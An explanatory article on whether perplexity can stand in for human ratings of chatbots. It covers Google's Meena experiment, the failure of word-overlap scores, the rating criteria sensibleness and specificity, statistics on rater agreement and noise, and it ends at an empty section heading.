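# Perplexity, human ratings of chatbots, and when a cheap metric can replace the raters

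## Perplexity, human ratings and the case for a cheap substitute

Perplexity is a measure from information theory of how well a language model predicts text that people wrote, and a computer can calculate it without human help. Human ratings of a chatbot, in which people read and judge its replies, take time and money for every version of the system. Developers need ratings often because they compare many slightly different versions, and the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls this constant rating "expensive, inconvenient, and tiresome" for the people involved.

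An automatic metric that tracked the ratings would save most of that labour. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google reported that perplexity did so almost perfectly across versions of their chatbot Meena. The result surprised them because earlier automatic scores had done badly. Developers have since argued about how widely it applies, and much of the argument is about what perplexity measures and at which stage of a chatbot's development it does so.

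### From next-token probabilities to a chatbot

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In English a token is usually a whole word, but the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and, by Jurafsky and Martin's count, 27 tokens. In one of their examples, a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The other tokens in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it works with, share the remaining probability.

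Developers get these probabilities by next-token training, also called pretraining. A neural network processes enormous amounts of text, predicting each token from the ones before it. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that token more probable in future. The network gains knowledge as a by-product, since it is unlikely to give "Virginia Woolf" a high probability after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" unless those numbers encode something about books.

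After this stage, a network continues text rather than answering it. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that responded to "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road." Developers correct this in post-training. They train the network on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses of which a person or another model preferred one. Lately they also reward it for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. Google trained Meena only to predict the next token, on 40 billion words of social media conversation, with no post-training, so the 2020 result comes from a simpler kind of system than today's assistants.

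Decoding is the rule that turns the probabilities into a reply. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, runs the network again and repeats until the reply ends. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature raises or lowers the chance of drawing less probable tokens. Beam search keeps several partial replies and returns the most probable complete reply it finds. The choice of rule affects the replies a good deal. To the question "Why do you like the ocean?", beam search on the best Meena network gave ten replies that were nearly all variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love it." Sampling from the same network gave replies about snorkelling, the smell of the beach and a degree in marine biology.

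### What perplexity measures

To compute perplexity, a developer takes a text that the model has never seen in training and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually occurs in it. If the text has N tokens and their probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right) = \left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

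The quantity −ln p is called the "surprise" of a token. It is zero for a token with probability 1 and grows as the probability falls. The left-hand form, which Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* also gives, averages the surprise and takes the exponential. The right-hand form, from the textbook's chapter *N-gram Language Models*, gives the same number by inverting the probability of the whole text and taking the Nth root to correct for length.

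Suppose a person in a test conversation replied "Sounds good to me", in four tokens, and the model gave these tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0025. One divided by 0.0025 is 400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, about 4.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four or five equally likely tokens at each step. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1, when the model gives every token a probability of 1. A single token with a very low probability can raise the perplexity a lot. If the last token had received 0.001 instead of 0.2, the perplexity would have been nearly 17.

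The textbook describes three very simple models trained on 38 million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The model that used only how common each word is had a perplexity of 962. Using the preceding word as well lowered it to 170, and using the two preceding words lowered it to 109.

Developers compute a chatbot's perplexity on reference replies, which are the replies people gave in recorded conversations. The chatbot doesn't generate any replies of its own, so perplexity is quick to compute and doesn't depend on the decoding method. Adiwardana and colleagues describe it as a measure of how accurately the model anticipates what people will say next. If the test conversations have leaked into the training data, the perplexity will be artificially low. The test text also has to resemble the intended use, because a model can predict one sort of writing well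 and another badly.

Perplexities from models with different vocabularies are not comparable. Meena's best version scored 10.2, which can't be compared with the 109 above because the newspaper models predicted whole words, while Meena predicted word pieces from a vocabulary of 8,000. Suppose a second model splits the four-token reply "Sounds good to me" into eight smaller tokens and gives the whole reply the same probability, 0.0025. Its perplexity is the eighth root of 400, about 2.1, which is less than half the first model's even though both predicted the reply equally well.

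The usual remedy is to divide by a length that doesn't depend on how a model splits the text into tokens. The common choice is bits per byte, which is the total surprise in bits divided by the number of bytes the text takes up in storage. Both models in the example score about 0.5. *Byte Language Models* (2026) still uses this measure, on 18,523 documents from the validation set for OLMo 3, an open language model. However, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) cites the makers of the Paloma benchmark, who report bits per byte themselves but hold that it only partly corrects for different vocabularies and that a fixed vocabulary is better.

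### Word-overlap scores, and how they failed on conversation

Before perplexity, chatbot developers used other cheap scores from machine translation and summarization. These compare a system's output with a text written by a person. BLEU, from translation, counts the words and short runs of words that the two texts share and penalises output that is too short. ROUGE, from summarization, has several versions, one of which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. These scores had agreed reasonably well with human judges in their original fields, needed no raters once somebody had written the references, and measured the text a system produced.

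Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU assume that a good output will share words with the reference. This assumption fails in conversation, because a message usually has many more good replies than a sentence has good translations. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speaker who suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active. A model's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is reasonable but shares no words with the reference, so it gets a BLEU score of 0.

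They then measured how much this matters. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical support chats, and prepared five replies to each. One was a random line from elsewhere in the test data, two came from programs that pick an existing reply from a collection, one from a neural network that writes its own, and one from a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 (not appropriate or sensible in context) to 5 (very reasonable). Rating 200 replies therefore took 5,000 judgements, which helps explain why people want a substitute. The analysis left out two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the others'.

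The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the human ratings, where 1 means both put the replies in the same order and 0 means no relation. BLEU-2 counts runs of up to two words and BLEU-4 runs of up to four. METEOR is similar to BLEU but also accepts synonyms. The embedding average represents words as lists of numbers and compares their meanings, ignoring whether the words themselves match.

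| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On the Ubuntu chats, no score had a statistically significant relation to the ratings. On Twitter the best score, BLEU-2, correlated only weakly with them, and the researchers suspected that much of even this correlation came from the many replies that scored exactly 0. When they removed punctuation and common words such as "the", the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Replies close in length to the reference also got markedly higher BLEU scores than much longer or shorter ones, although the human ratings of the two groups hardly differed (2.66 against 2.57). The last row of the table rules out the explanation that quality in conversation is a matter of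 taste, at least for replies that differ as much as these.

On Ubuntu, the embedding average gave one neural model 0.58 and another 0.13, with margins of error of 0.003. Those figures could make a developer too confident in the ranking, because the scores of individual replies had no significant relation to people's ratings. The small margins come from a large test set and are not evidence that the score measures quality.

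This study was small, with 100 replies per domain and a single reference for each conversation. It also left out perplexity, because Liu and colleagues wanted scores that do not depend on the model under test, and perplexity is computed from that model's own probabilities. Perplexity also does not grade the individual replies a system produces, and it is not defined for programs that only retrieve existing replies. So their result is not evidence against perplexity, which had still not been tested against human ratings when Google adopted it. The older scores stayed in use after the study. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, surveyed 20 papers on open-ended chatbots published from 2018 onward and found that 14 used BLEU, 7 perplexity and 2 ROUGE. Most of the 20 also collected human ratings.

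Liu and colleagues ended by suggesting that a metric that can judge replies might be no easier to build than a good chatbot, in which case people would still be needed to evaluate replies. Chatbots have since become very good, and Jurafsky and Martin report that developers now commonly have one language model rate another.

### When a cheap metric could replace the raters

Whatever the metric, five conditions have to hold before a developer can drop the raters and trust it.

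1. The ratings must measure what the developer cares about. A metric that reproduces the ratings perfectly also reproduces their blind spots. Liu and colleagues asked only whether a reply was appropriate in context, which is a sensible question about small talk and a poor test of a bot that gives medical advice.

2. The metric must move with the ratings across the systems under comparison. Liu and colleagues looked at response-level correlation, the agreement between score and rating reply by reply. A developer choosing between versions needs system-level correlation, the agreement between average scores and average ratings across whole systems. A score that is mostly noise on single replies could in principle still rank systems correctly, since noise averages out over thousands of replies. It could also tell a terrible system from a good one and be useless between two good ones.

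3. The agreement must hold for the kind of change the developer is making. More training or a larger network changes the model's probabilities, and so its perplexity. A new decoding rule leaves perplexity exactly where it was, yet Adiwardana and colleagues raised Meena's human ratings by changing the decoding alone. Post-training is harder to call, because it can pull a model toward replies that people prefer and away from the ones they typically write.

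4. The agreement must survive optimisation. Jurafsky and Martin invoke Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, warn that a chatbot optimised for a stand-in metric could push the metric up while the conversation gets no better, and that one trained only to lower perplexity might never ask the user a question, or might return to the same topic over and over. Perplexity is especially exposed here, because next-token training lowers it directly. Adiwardana and colleagues count that as an advantage, since developers can train for the very thing they measure. It is one for as long as the agreement lasts.

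5. The ratings saved must be worth more than the errors let in. That depends on what happens after a mistake. A developer who screens fifty versions by perplexity and has people rate the best three will catch many of the metric's errors at the second step, though not a good version thrown out at the first. *N-gram Language Models* gives similar advice: confirm a gain in perplexity on a real task whenever possible. If nobody rates the winner before release, the users find the errors.

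## What human raters judge: sensibleness, specificity and engagingness

An automatic metric that replaces human raters is meant to predict their answers to a particular question, so it matters what they were asked. This varies widely between papers. Of the 20 papers that Finch and Choi surveyed, 16 had people rate replies on named qualities. These papers used 21 different names, 11 of which appear in only one paper. Nine papers asked about fluency, but some rated it from 0 to 2 and another from 1 to 10.

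Google's team wanted a rating task that crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, could easily understand. After several rounds of pilots, they settled on two yes/no questions, because extra questions had added no information and more subjective ones had lowered agreement between raters.

### The two questions put to Meena's raters

Adiwardana and colleagues showed raters a conversation and the chatbot's reply, and asked whether the reply made sense in context. They told raters to use common sense and reject any reply that was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. Sensibleness is the share of replies that raters judged to make sense.

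If a reply made sense, the rater then judged whether it was specific to the context. If someone says "I love tennis" and the chatbot answers "That's nice", the answer makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, so the rater should mark it "not specific". "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is both sensible and specific. A reply that makes no sense automatically counts as not specific, so specificity is the share of all replies that meet both criteria.

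The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the mean of the two shares, so a reply effectively scores 0 if it makes no sense, 0.5 if it is sensible but generic, and 1 if it is sensible and specific.

To show why sensibleness alone was not enough, the team built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters called 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft that is clearly better at conversation. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were. SSA therefore correctly ranked DialoGPT higher, at 51% against GenericBot's 35%.

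This correction is only partial. A bot that always made sense but never said anything specific would score 50%, level with DialoGPT. The average can also hide differences between bots. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, tied at 56% in live conversation, but Mitsuku made sense more often (72% against 68%) and Cleverbot was more specific (45% against 40%).

People don't score 100% either, because they misunderstand each other, make jokes that fall flat, and sometimes have little to say. When crowd workers wrote replies to prepared prompts, other raters found 94% of the replies sensible and 69% specific, for an SSA of 82%. When company volunteers chatted with each other, the figures were 97% and 75%, for an SSA of 86%. A chatbot could score higher than people on specificity without becoming more humanlike.

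### Fluency, humanness and engagingness

A reply is fluent if it reads as natural, grammatical language. In one of the Meena test conversations, a speaker says that Fiji is their favourite island, and the other asks what is nice about it. Cleverbot, replying as the first speaker, answered "The title is self explanatory." That reply is fluent but neither sensible nor specific.

Fluency can also be high in bad conversations. Finch and Choi took 100 conversations with a chatbot from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition for universities, and one of them, as the expert rater, scored each on several qualities. The conversations rated lowest overall, 1 out of 5, averaged 5.00 for grammar. Hand-written replies kept the chatbot's grammar good throughout, so its grammar scores varied too little to track overall quality.

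Humanness is whether a reply looks like one a person might give. To check that SSA captured it, Adiwardana and colleagues ran the prepared prompts again and asked raters only whether each reply was "human-like". Across the chatbots and one set of human replies, a straight-line fit between SSA and the share of "human-like" labels had an R² of 0.96, meaning that the fit accounted for 96% of the variation in that share. Because the fit rests on a small number of systems of very different quality, it is good evidence that SSA can distinguish a poor chatbot from a person, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish two chatbots that are nearly equal.

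Engagingness is how much a rater would want to keep talking to the chatbot, and it can differ from humanness. Adiwardana and colleagues cite earlier work by Abigail See and colleagues, whose chatbots came near human level on engagingness but stayed well short of it on humanness. Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain the low SSA, 31%, of XiaoIce, a Mandarin-language chatbot designed to keep users coming back over the long term. Volunteers still said that XiaoIce's replies showed empathy and personality. The low score also has other possible causes. For instance, most of the volunteers shared one account, which XiaoIce's makers said would confuse its profile of the user.

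Sensibleness overlaps with factual accuracy, since raters were told to reject factually wrong replies. But they relied on common sense and did not check sources, so a plausible falsehood could pass. Groundedness, meaning whether a source supports the claim, needs a separate test.

### Prepared prompts and live conversation

The Meena team collected ratings in two ways. In static evaluation, every chatbot replied to the same 1,477 conversations of one to three turns, and five raters labelled each reply. In interactive evaluation, a rater chatted with the bot about anything and labelled each of its replies. These chats ran from 14 to 28 turns, and the team collected 100 for each version of Meena.

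Static evaluation is cheaper and tests every system on the same contexts, but Finch and Choi point out that a single reply to a fixed context can't reveal that a chatbot repeats itself, contradicts itself or forgets what the user told it. Interactive evaluation can reveal these faults, but the chatbot's own replies then affect the conversation on which it is judged.

Chatbots can rank differently on prepared prompts than in live conversation. DialoGPT beat Cleverbot by 51% to 44% on SSA with prepared prompts, but Cleverbot beat DialoGPT by 56% to 48% in live conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues suspect that Cleverbot steered the live chats toward topics it handled well, and that greetings and goodbyes, which it also handled well, made up a good part of them. A metric that agreed perfectly with one set of ratings would rank these two chatbots in the opposite order from the other set.

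Ratings may also depend on whether the rater took part in the conversation. The Alexa Prize users had scored their own conversations from 1 to 5, and Finch and Choi compared these scores with their expert's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.13, or 0.22 when they reduced the scale to "low" and "high". The expert gave the top score to 3 conversations, and the users gave it to 20. Because there was only one expert, the study can't separate the effect of being an outsider from that person's strictness.

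### Rating one chatbot or comparing two

Researchers also have to choose whether raters judge each reply (per-turn rating) or the conversation as a whole (per-dialogue rating). Either way, raters can judge one chatbot at a time, often on a Likert scale (a numbered scale, typically from 1 to 5), or choose between two.

In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) argued for comparing two whole conversations. Raters use numbered scales differently, and the first chatbot they see affects their scores for the next, so scores from separate studies are hard to compare. In ACUTE-Eval, a rater sees two conversations side by side, each between a chatbot and a person, with the chatbots' lines highlighted. The rater answers a single question by picking one of the two chatbots, and is encouraged to give a short reason. To check the raters, the first comparison is between a conversation between two people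 and one with a weak chatbot, and the researchers discard the work of anyone who prefers the weak chatbot.

Li and colleagues tested 13 question wordings to see which produced the most agreement among raters. For engagingness, the best was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", on which 87.5% of raters made the same choice. For interestingness, the best wording reached 86.7%, while "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" reached only 69.6%. They tested each wording on one pair of conversations with about 20 raters, so the gap between the two interestingness wordings amounts to three or four people.

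In a cheaper variant of the method, called self-chat, each chatbot talks to itself and people only compare the conversations. This mostly gave the same ranking as conversations with people. The exception was a chatbot from the company Hugging Face, which won 55% of its comparisons against a simple baseline in conversations with people but 26% in self-chat, because its self-chats quickly degenerated.

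Li and colleagues describe ACUTE-Eval as more sensitive than Likert scores, meaning that it more often finds a statistically significant difference between two chatbots, but their own results are mixed. Nine pairs of chatbots had published Likert scores for engagingness, and those scores differed significantly for five pairs. ACUTE-Eval found a significant difference for all nine when it used self-chats, but for only three when it used the more realistic conversations between chatbots and people.

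Pairwise rating did worse in a later comparison. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) had raters judge four chatbots on eight qualities, for 48 possible differences across six pairs of chatbots. With the same number of conversations per chatbot, scoring every reply from 1 to 5 detected 26 significant differences, scoring whole conversations detected 18, and comparing conversations side by side detected 6. Part of the gap may be because raters in this study could answer "neither" when they couldn't tell two conversations apart, whereas ACUTE-Eval forces a choice.

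Pairwise comparisons seem to give similar results when other researchers repeat them. Li, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *LEGOEval*, reran an ACUTE-Eval comparison between Meena and Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot. In the original, raters chose BlenderBot 75% of the time for engagingness and 65% for humanness. In the repeat, with 114 comparisons, the figures were 72% and 68%.

### Which method detects which difference

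In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested five methods of human evaluation on the same set of chatbots. They compared the version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) with three close relatives. One was the same model without the rule that every reply must be at least 20 tokens long, and another had only 90 million parameters. The third was the same size as the original but had not been fine-tuned on conversations that researchers had collected for the purpose.

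The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the full BlenderBot won on rater preference. A result of 50% means the method detected no difference. For the methods that rate one chatbot at a time, Smith and colleagues drew ratings of two chatbots at random and counted how often BlenderBot's were higher.

| BlenderBot against | Pairwise, per turn | Pairwise, per dialogue | Pairwise, self-chat | One chatbot, per turn | One chatbot, per dialogue |
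|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74 | 77 | 82 | 55 | 58 |
| Smaller network | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| No fine-tuning | 93 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 71 |

Raters noticed the difference in length mainly when they saw the two chatbots side by side. They noticed the missing fine-tuning most when they were in a conversation and chose between two candidate replies, probably because the model without it often gave replies that didn't fit. No rating method showed much difference between the large and small networks, though scoring one whole conversation at a time showed slightly more than the others.

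These figures measure sensitivity only if the full BlenderBot really is better. Smith and colleagues expected it to be, and for the two per-turn methods they chose the turns and the scoring rule that separated the models most. The assumption is safe for fine-tuning but less so for size, because an earlier ACUTE-Eval comparison found no significant difference between the large and small networks.

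They also found that ratings of a single chatbot depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because a different mix of crowd workers was online, so the team had to collect ratings for all four models at the same time. Final scores for a conversation followed the ratings of its later turns more closely than those of its earlier ones, which suggests that raters mostly remembered the end.

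When raters chose between two replies at each turn, BlenderBot's win rates were similar whether the question was about preference, humanness or interest. When they instead rated one chatbot at a time and saw all three questions together, they marked 70% of BlenderBot's replies as human-like but only 44% as interesting. So whether engagingness and humanness look like different qualities depends partly on how researchers set up the rating task.

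### How rater noise limits any metric

Meena's raters gave the same sensibleness label 76% of the time and the same specificity label 66% of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance, which Krippendorff's alpha corrects for. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

Adiwardana and colleagues report an alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. If 71% of all labels are "sensible", two raters who labelled at random in that proportion would both say "sensible" 50.4% of the time and both say "not sensible" 8.4% of the time, so they would disagree 41.2% of the time. Real raters disagreed about sensibleness 24% of the time, which gives an alpha of 1 − 24/41.2, or about 0.42.

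This noise limits how well any metric can correlate with the labels. If we treat 0.42 as the reliability of a single label, then 42% of the variation in labels comes from real differences between replies and the rest from rater noise. A perfect metric would give each reply its true value, meaning the average label from an unlimited pool of similar raters. It couldn't predict the noise, which is unrelated to the true value, so its correlation with single labels would be the square root of the reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) also uses this standard result to set a ceiling for models that predict human judgments of images. The square root of 0.42 is about 0.65, so even a perfect metric would correlate with single sensibleness labels at no more than about 0.65.

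Averaging several labels cancels part of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *SCRIBE* (2026) applies in the same way, gives the reliability of the mean of n labels from the reliability ρ of one:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}, \qquad \text{highest possible correlation} = \sqrt{\rho_n}$$

With five labels per reply and ρ = 0.42, the reliability rises to 0.78 and the ceiling to 0.89. For specificity, the ceiling is 0.55 against single labels and 0.83 against the mean of five. A metric that correlates at 0.6 with single sensibleness labels is therefore close to the ceiling, but one that correlates at 0.6 with the mean of five could still improve a lot.

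Alpha only approximates reliability, and the formula assumes that raters make independent errors and that all replies are equally hard to judge. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the ceiling without assuming equal difficulty and tests it on ratings of speech, films and music. If the theory is right, the square of the ceiling should match the correlation between the average ratings of two separate groups of people. For 4,974 speech clips, the predicted and observed correlations were both 0.80. For 20,100 speech clips with much noisier ratings, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the observed one was 0.30.

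The same arithmetic applies to the 2016 study of word-overlap scores, where one half of the raters agreed with the other half at 0.95. Most of the difference between that figure and Meena's 0.42 comes from averaging. Each half was the average of about a dozen people, and a dozen raters with a single-label reliability of 0.42 would reach 0.90 when averaged. With all of that study's raters combined, a perfect metric could have scored close to 0.99, so noise in the ratings can't explain BLEU's score of 0.36.

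Those ceilings apply to single replies. Average scores for whole chatbots vary much less. Adiwardana and colleagues took their best version of Meena trained only to predict the next token and evaluated it seven times in each setting, sampling new replies each time. The standard deviation of its SSA was 2 percentage points on the prepared prompts and 1 point in live conversation.

Whether 2 points of noise matters depends on how much the chatbots differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100/(100 + 4), or 0.96, and the correlation ceiling is 0.98. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the reliability is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, and the ceiling drops to 0.71. So the same metric could correlate almost perfectly with the ratings across a wide range of chatbots but only moderately among a few good ones with similar scores.

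More ratings reduce only random error. If most raters like longer replies, or if Tuesday's raters are harsher than Monday's, the average will keep that bias however many ratings it includes.

### Agreement on recent assistants

Meena's raters often had to separate sense from nonsense. Recent assistants seldom produce nonsense, so a yes/no question about sense no longer measures the same thing. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to script conversations about everyday tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a phone. Models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote the next turn, and five people judged whether each reply was a reasonable way to continue.

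The scores for reasonableness were nearly the same for all the models. In pilot studies, the raters had also struggled to choose the more reasonable of two reasonable replies. With so little variation to predict, even a good metric could have a low correlation with the ratings. The raters also disagreed on some individual replies. Subasic and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.33, with all five raters agreeing on about a quarter of the items. Their raters were judging how closely each reply matched the writer's own in content and style as well, so these figures don't describe reasonableness alone.

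Chance-corrected measures of agreement can also be low when nearly everything passes. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) had people rate how natural the user's turns were in its test conversations. A majority of raters found 82% of the 421 turns natural, yet alpha was only 0.069. This is partly because two raters will agree 82% of the time by chance if nine labels in ten are "natural". It is also because the raters really disagreed: one called 12% of the turns natural and another called all of them natural.

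Raters agree more in other studies, and their agreement seems to depend more on the question they are asked than on the age of the chatbot. For chatbots that recommend things to users, *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports an average alpha of 0.44 over several qualities, compared with 0.33 on an older dataset. That is about the same as the agreement among Meena's raters on sensibleness. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that carry out tasks, reports agreement of 0.69 for coherence and 0.66 for helpfulness on 60 conversations.

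Raters agree even more when the question is narrower. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters decided whether a reply broke one specific rule, and pairs agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Expertise may help as well. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies and reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on whether it helped the user see the problem differently, though the second figure has an uncertainty range of 0.39 to 0.85. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 replies, and the average correlation between any two raters was 0.97. When raters agree this closely, noise in their ratings puts almost no limit on how well a metric can correlate with them.

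The figures come from different statistics and different mixes of good and bad replies, so they support only a rough ranking. They fit the results of *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, which tested narrow and broad questions on the same conversations. Raters agreed more on most of its yes/no labels, such as whether a reply contradicted common knowledge or ignored what the user had just said, than on 1-to-5 scores or comparisons. Together, the yes/no labels also better explained the overall ratings from the people who had talked to the chatbots. Errors of common sense, which Meena's raters would have marked as not sensible, were among the strongest predictors of those ratings.

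## The Meena experiment: perplexity against sensibleness and specificity

Google's case that perplexity can replace raters rests on one experiment. The Meena team trained several versions of the same chatbot, computed each version's perplexity, had people rate its replies for sensibleness and specificity (averaged as SSA), and fitted a straight line to the perplexity and SSA scores.

### What varied and what stayed fixed

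Every version learned from the same 867 million examples, which Adiwardana and colleagues extracted from public social media conversations. Each example pairs a message with up to seven earlier ones, and the network learns to predict the message from them. The team first removed messages that contained links, came from accounts with "bot" in the name, or were flagged as offensive by an automatic classifier.

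The versions differed in their number of layers, training steps, and attention heads, which are the units inside a layer that relate each token to other tokens. Some used the Transformer, the standard network design for language models, and others used the Evolved Transformer, a variant produced by an automated search. Some were trained on "hard" labels, the tokens that actually came next, and others on "soft" labels, the probabilities that another trained network gave to every possible token.

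All the versions used the same vocabulary, so their perplexities are comparable. They also used the same decoding rule, in which the program sampled 20 candidates for each reply at a temperature of 0.88 and returned the one the network gave the highest probability. A difference in ratings between two versions therefore came from the networks or from noise in the ratings.

People rated every version on prepared prompts and in live conversation. The 1,477 prepared prompts were 315 single messages, 500 two-message conversations and 662 three-message conversations. Five people rated each reply, which gave 7,385 judgements of sensibleness for each version. The 100 live conversations added at least 700 labelled replies per version.

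### How closely the ratings followed perplexity

The table gives the R² of each straight-line fit.

| Setting | Rating | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared prompts | Sensibleness | 0.93 |
| Prepared prompts | Specificity | 0.94 |
| Prepared prompts | SSA | 0.94 |
| Live conversation | SSA | 0.93 |

The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, also had the highest SSA of those trained only to predict the next token, at 72% in live conversation. Better decoding and a rule against repetition later raised its SSA to 79%.

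The correlation was just as strong in live conversation, where the raters could talk about anything, as it was with the prepared prompts. This suggests that the strong correlation doesn't just reflect the choice of prompts, most of which are small talk, with the longer ones extending the shorter ones. However, both sets of ratings came from the same networks, so they aren't two independent tests of perplexity.

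The team plotted one dot per version but did not give the number of versions in the text, and the confidence interval for the R² of 0.93 depends on that number. The usual 95% interval would run from about 0.60 to 0.99 with seven versions, and from 0.83 to 0.97 with twenty. Both intervals assume that the versions are independent samples from a larger population of chatbots, but they aren't independent because they are all versions of one chatbot.

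The noise in the ratings allows a rough estimate of how much the versions differed in quality. On the prepared prompts, the best version's SSA had a standard deviation of 2 points between repeat evaluations, or a variance of 4. A line that predicts SSA from perplexity can't predict this noise. If the noise was similar for the other versions and the line left only 6% of the variance unexplained, the total variance was at least 4/0.06, or about 67. This means the standard deviation across versions was at least about 8 points, so the set probably included some quite poor chatbots as well as good ones.

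With the same figures, the versions' scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two versions has an error of nearly 3 points. A developer who expects the next version to gain 2 points of SSA could not rely on the line to confirm it.

### Why better prediction should give better replies

There is a good argument that perplexity and human ratings correlate because they depend on the same abilities. In one of the prepared conversations, a speaker says they like films, mostly science fiction, and is then asked for a favourite. *Back to the Future* would be a sensible reply, and "I don't like movies" would contradict what the speaker had just said. To give the likely replies a high probability, a network has to identify the topic, retain the speaker's stated taste and encode which films are science fiction. A network that lacks any of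 these abilities will spread its probability over replies that people rarely give, so its perplexity will be higher. The same abilities make a network's own replies sensible and specific.

The argument has a mathematical form. Suppose the average reply has N tokens. Then

$$N \ln(\text{perplexity}) = H + D$$

H is the uncertainty in what people say, which no model can remove because people give different replies to the same message. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise caused by differences between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies of people's replies. D is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. If training reduced D to zero, replies sampled from the model would have the same distribution as people's replies, and raters would score them the same on average.

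The argument is weaker for models that are some way from that limit. A model could match people perfectly nine times in ten and produce gibberish the rest of the time. It would give each human reply 90% of the correct probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the reply's total surprise. For a ten-token reply, this raises a perplexity of 10.2 to only 10.3, even though a tenth of the model's sampled replies make no sense. Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives very low probability to what people say, but only slightly when it sometimes produces things they would never say. Meena's decoding rule would have hidden much of this problem, because gibberish rarely has the highest probability among 20 candidates.

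Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that a human-level SSA of 86% might be within reach if developers could lower perplexity further. They also warned that it was unclear whether the nearly linear relation would continue at lower perplexities. It can't continue indefinitely, since SSA stops at 100% and perplexity can't fall below the level set by H. Nobody knows that level for social media conversation, so developers can't tell from the line how much improvement remains. More training on the same data would not necessarily lower perplexity. The largest network had begun to overfit (its error on new text rose while its error on the training text kept falling), and the team had to adjust the training to prevent this.

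### Other explanations for the correlation

Larger networks that train for longer usually have lower perplexity and get better at other things too. So we can't tell from the Meena data whether perplexity captures what makes a reply good, or whether size and training improve perplexity and replies through partly separate routes. In the second case, the number of parameters might have predicted SSA nearly as well as perplexity did.

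Ratings do rise with model size in at least one other family of models. In *CHIRP*, Roger, Humane and colleagues (2025) compared 20 models that answer questions about images. Raters preferred the answers of models with larger language networks, even though standard benchmarks showed only a slight trend.

Meena's design reduces this problem a little because the team also varied the architecture and the labels. For example, after the same number of training steps, the largest Evolved Transformer had a perplexity of 10.2 and the largest ordinary Transformer had 10.7. Comparing perplexity and SSA scores within matched pairs like this one would help show whether perplexity predicts ratings when size and training time hardly change, but the published analysis pools all the versions.

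The cause of the correlation hardly matters to a developer training a larger version of the same chatbot, because lower perplexity still predicts higher ratings. It matters when a developer lowers perplexity another way, such as by fine-tuning on conversations that resemble the test set, because the experiment doesn't show that ratings would also rise.

The experiment also provides little evidence about using perplexity to compare different companies' chatbots. Google fitted the trend line only to versions of Meena, and its plot shows Cleverbot, Mitsuku, XiaoIce and DialoGPT only as horizontal lines marking their SSA.

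### Objections from Facebook's researchers

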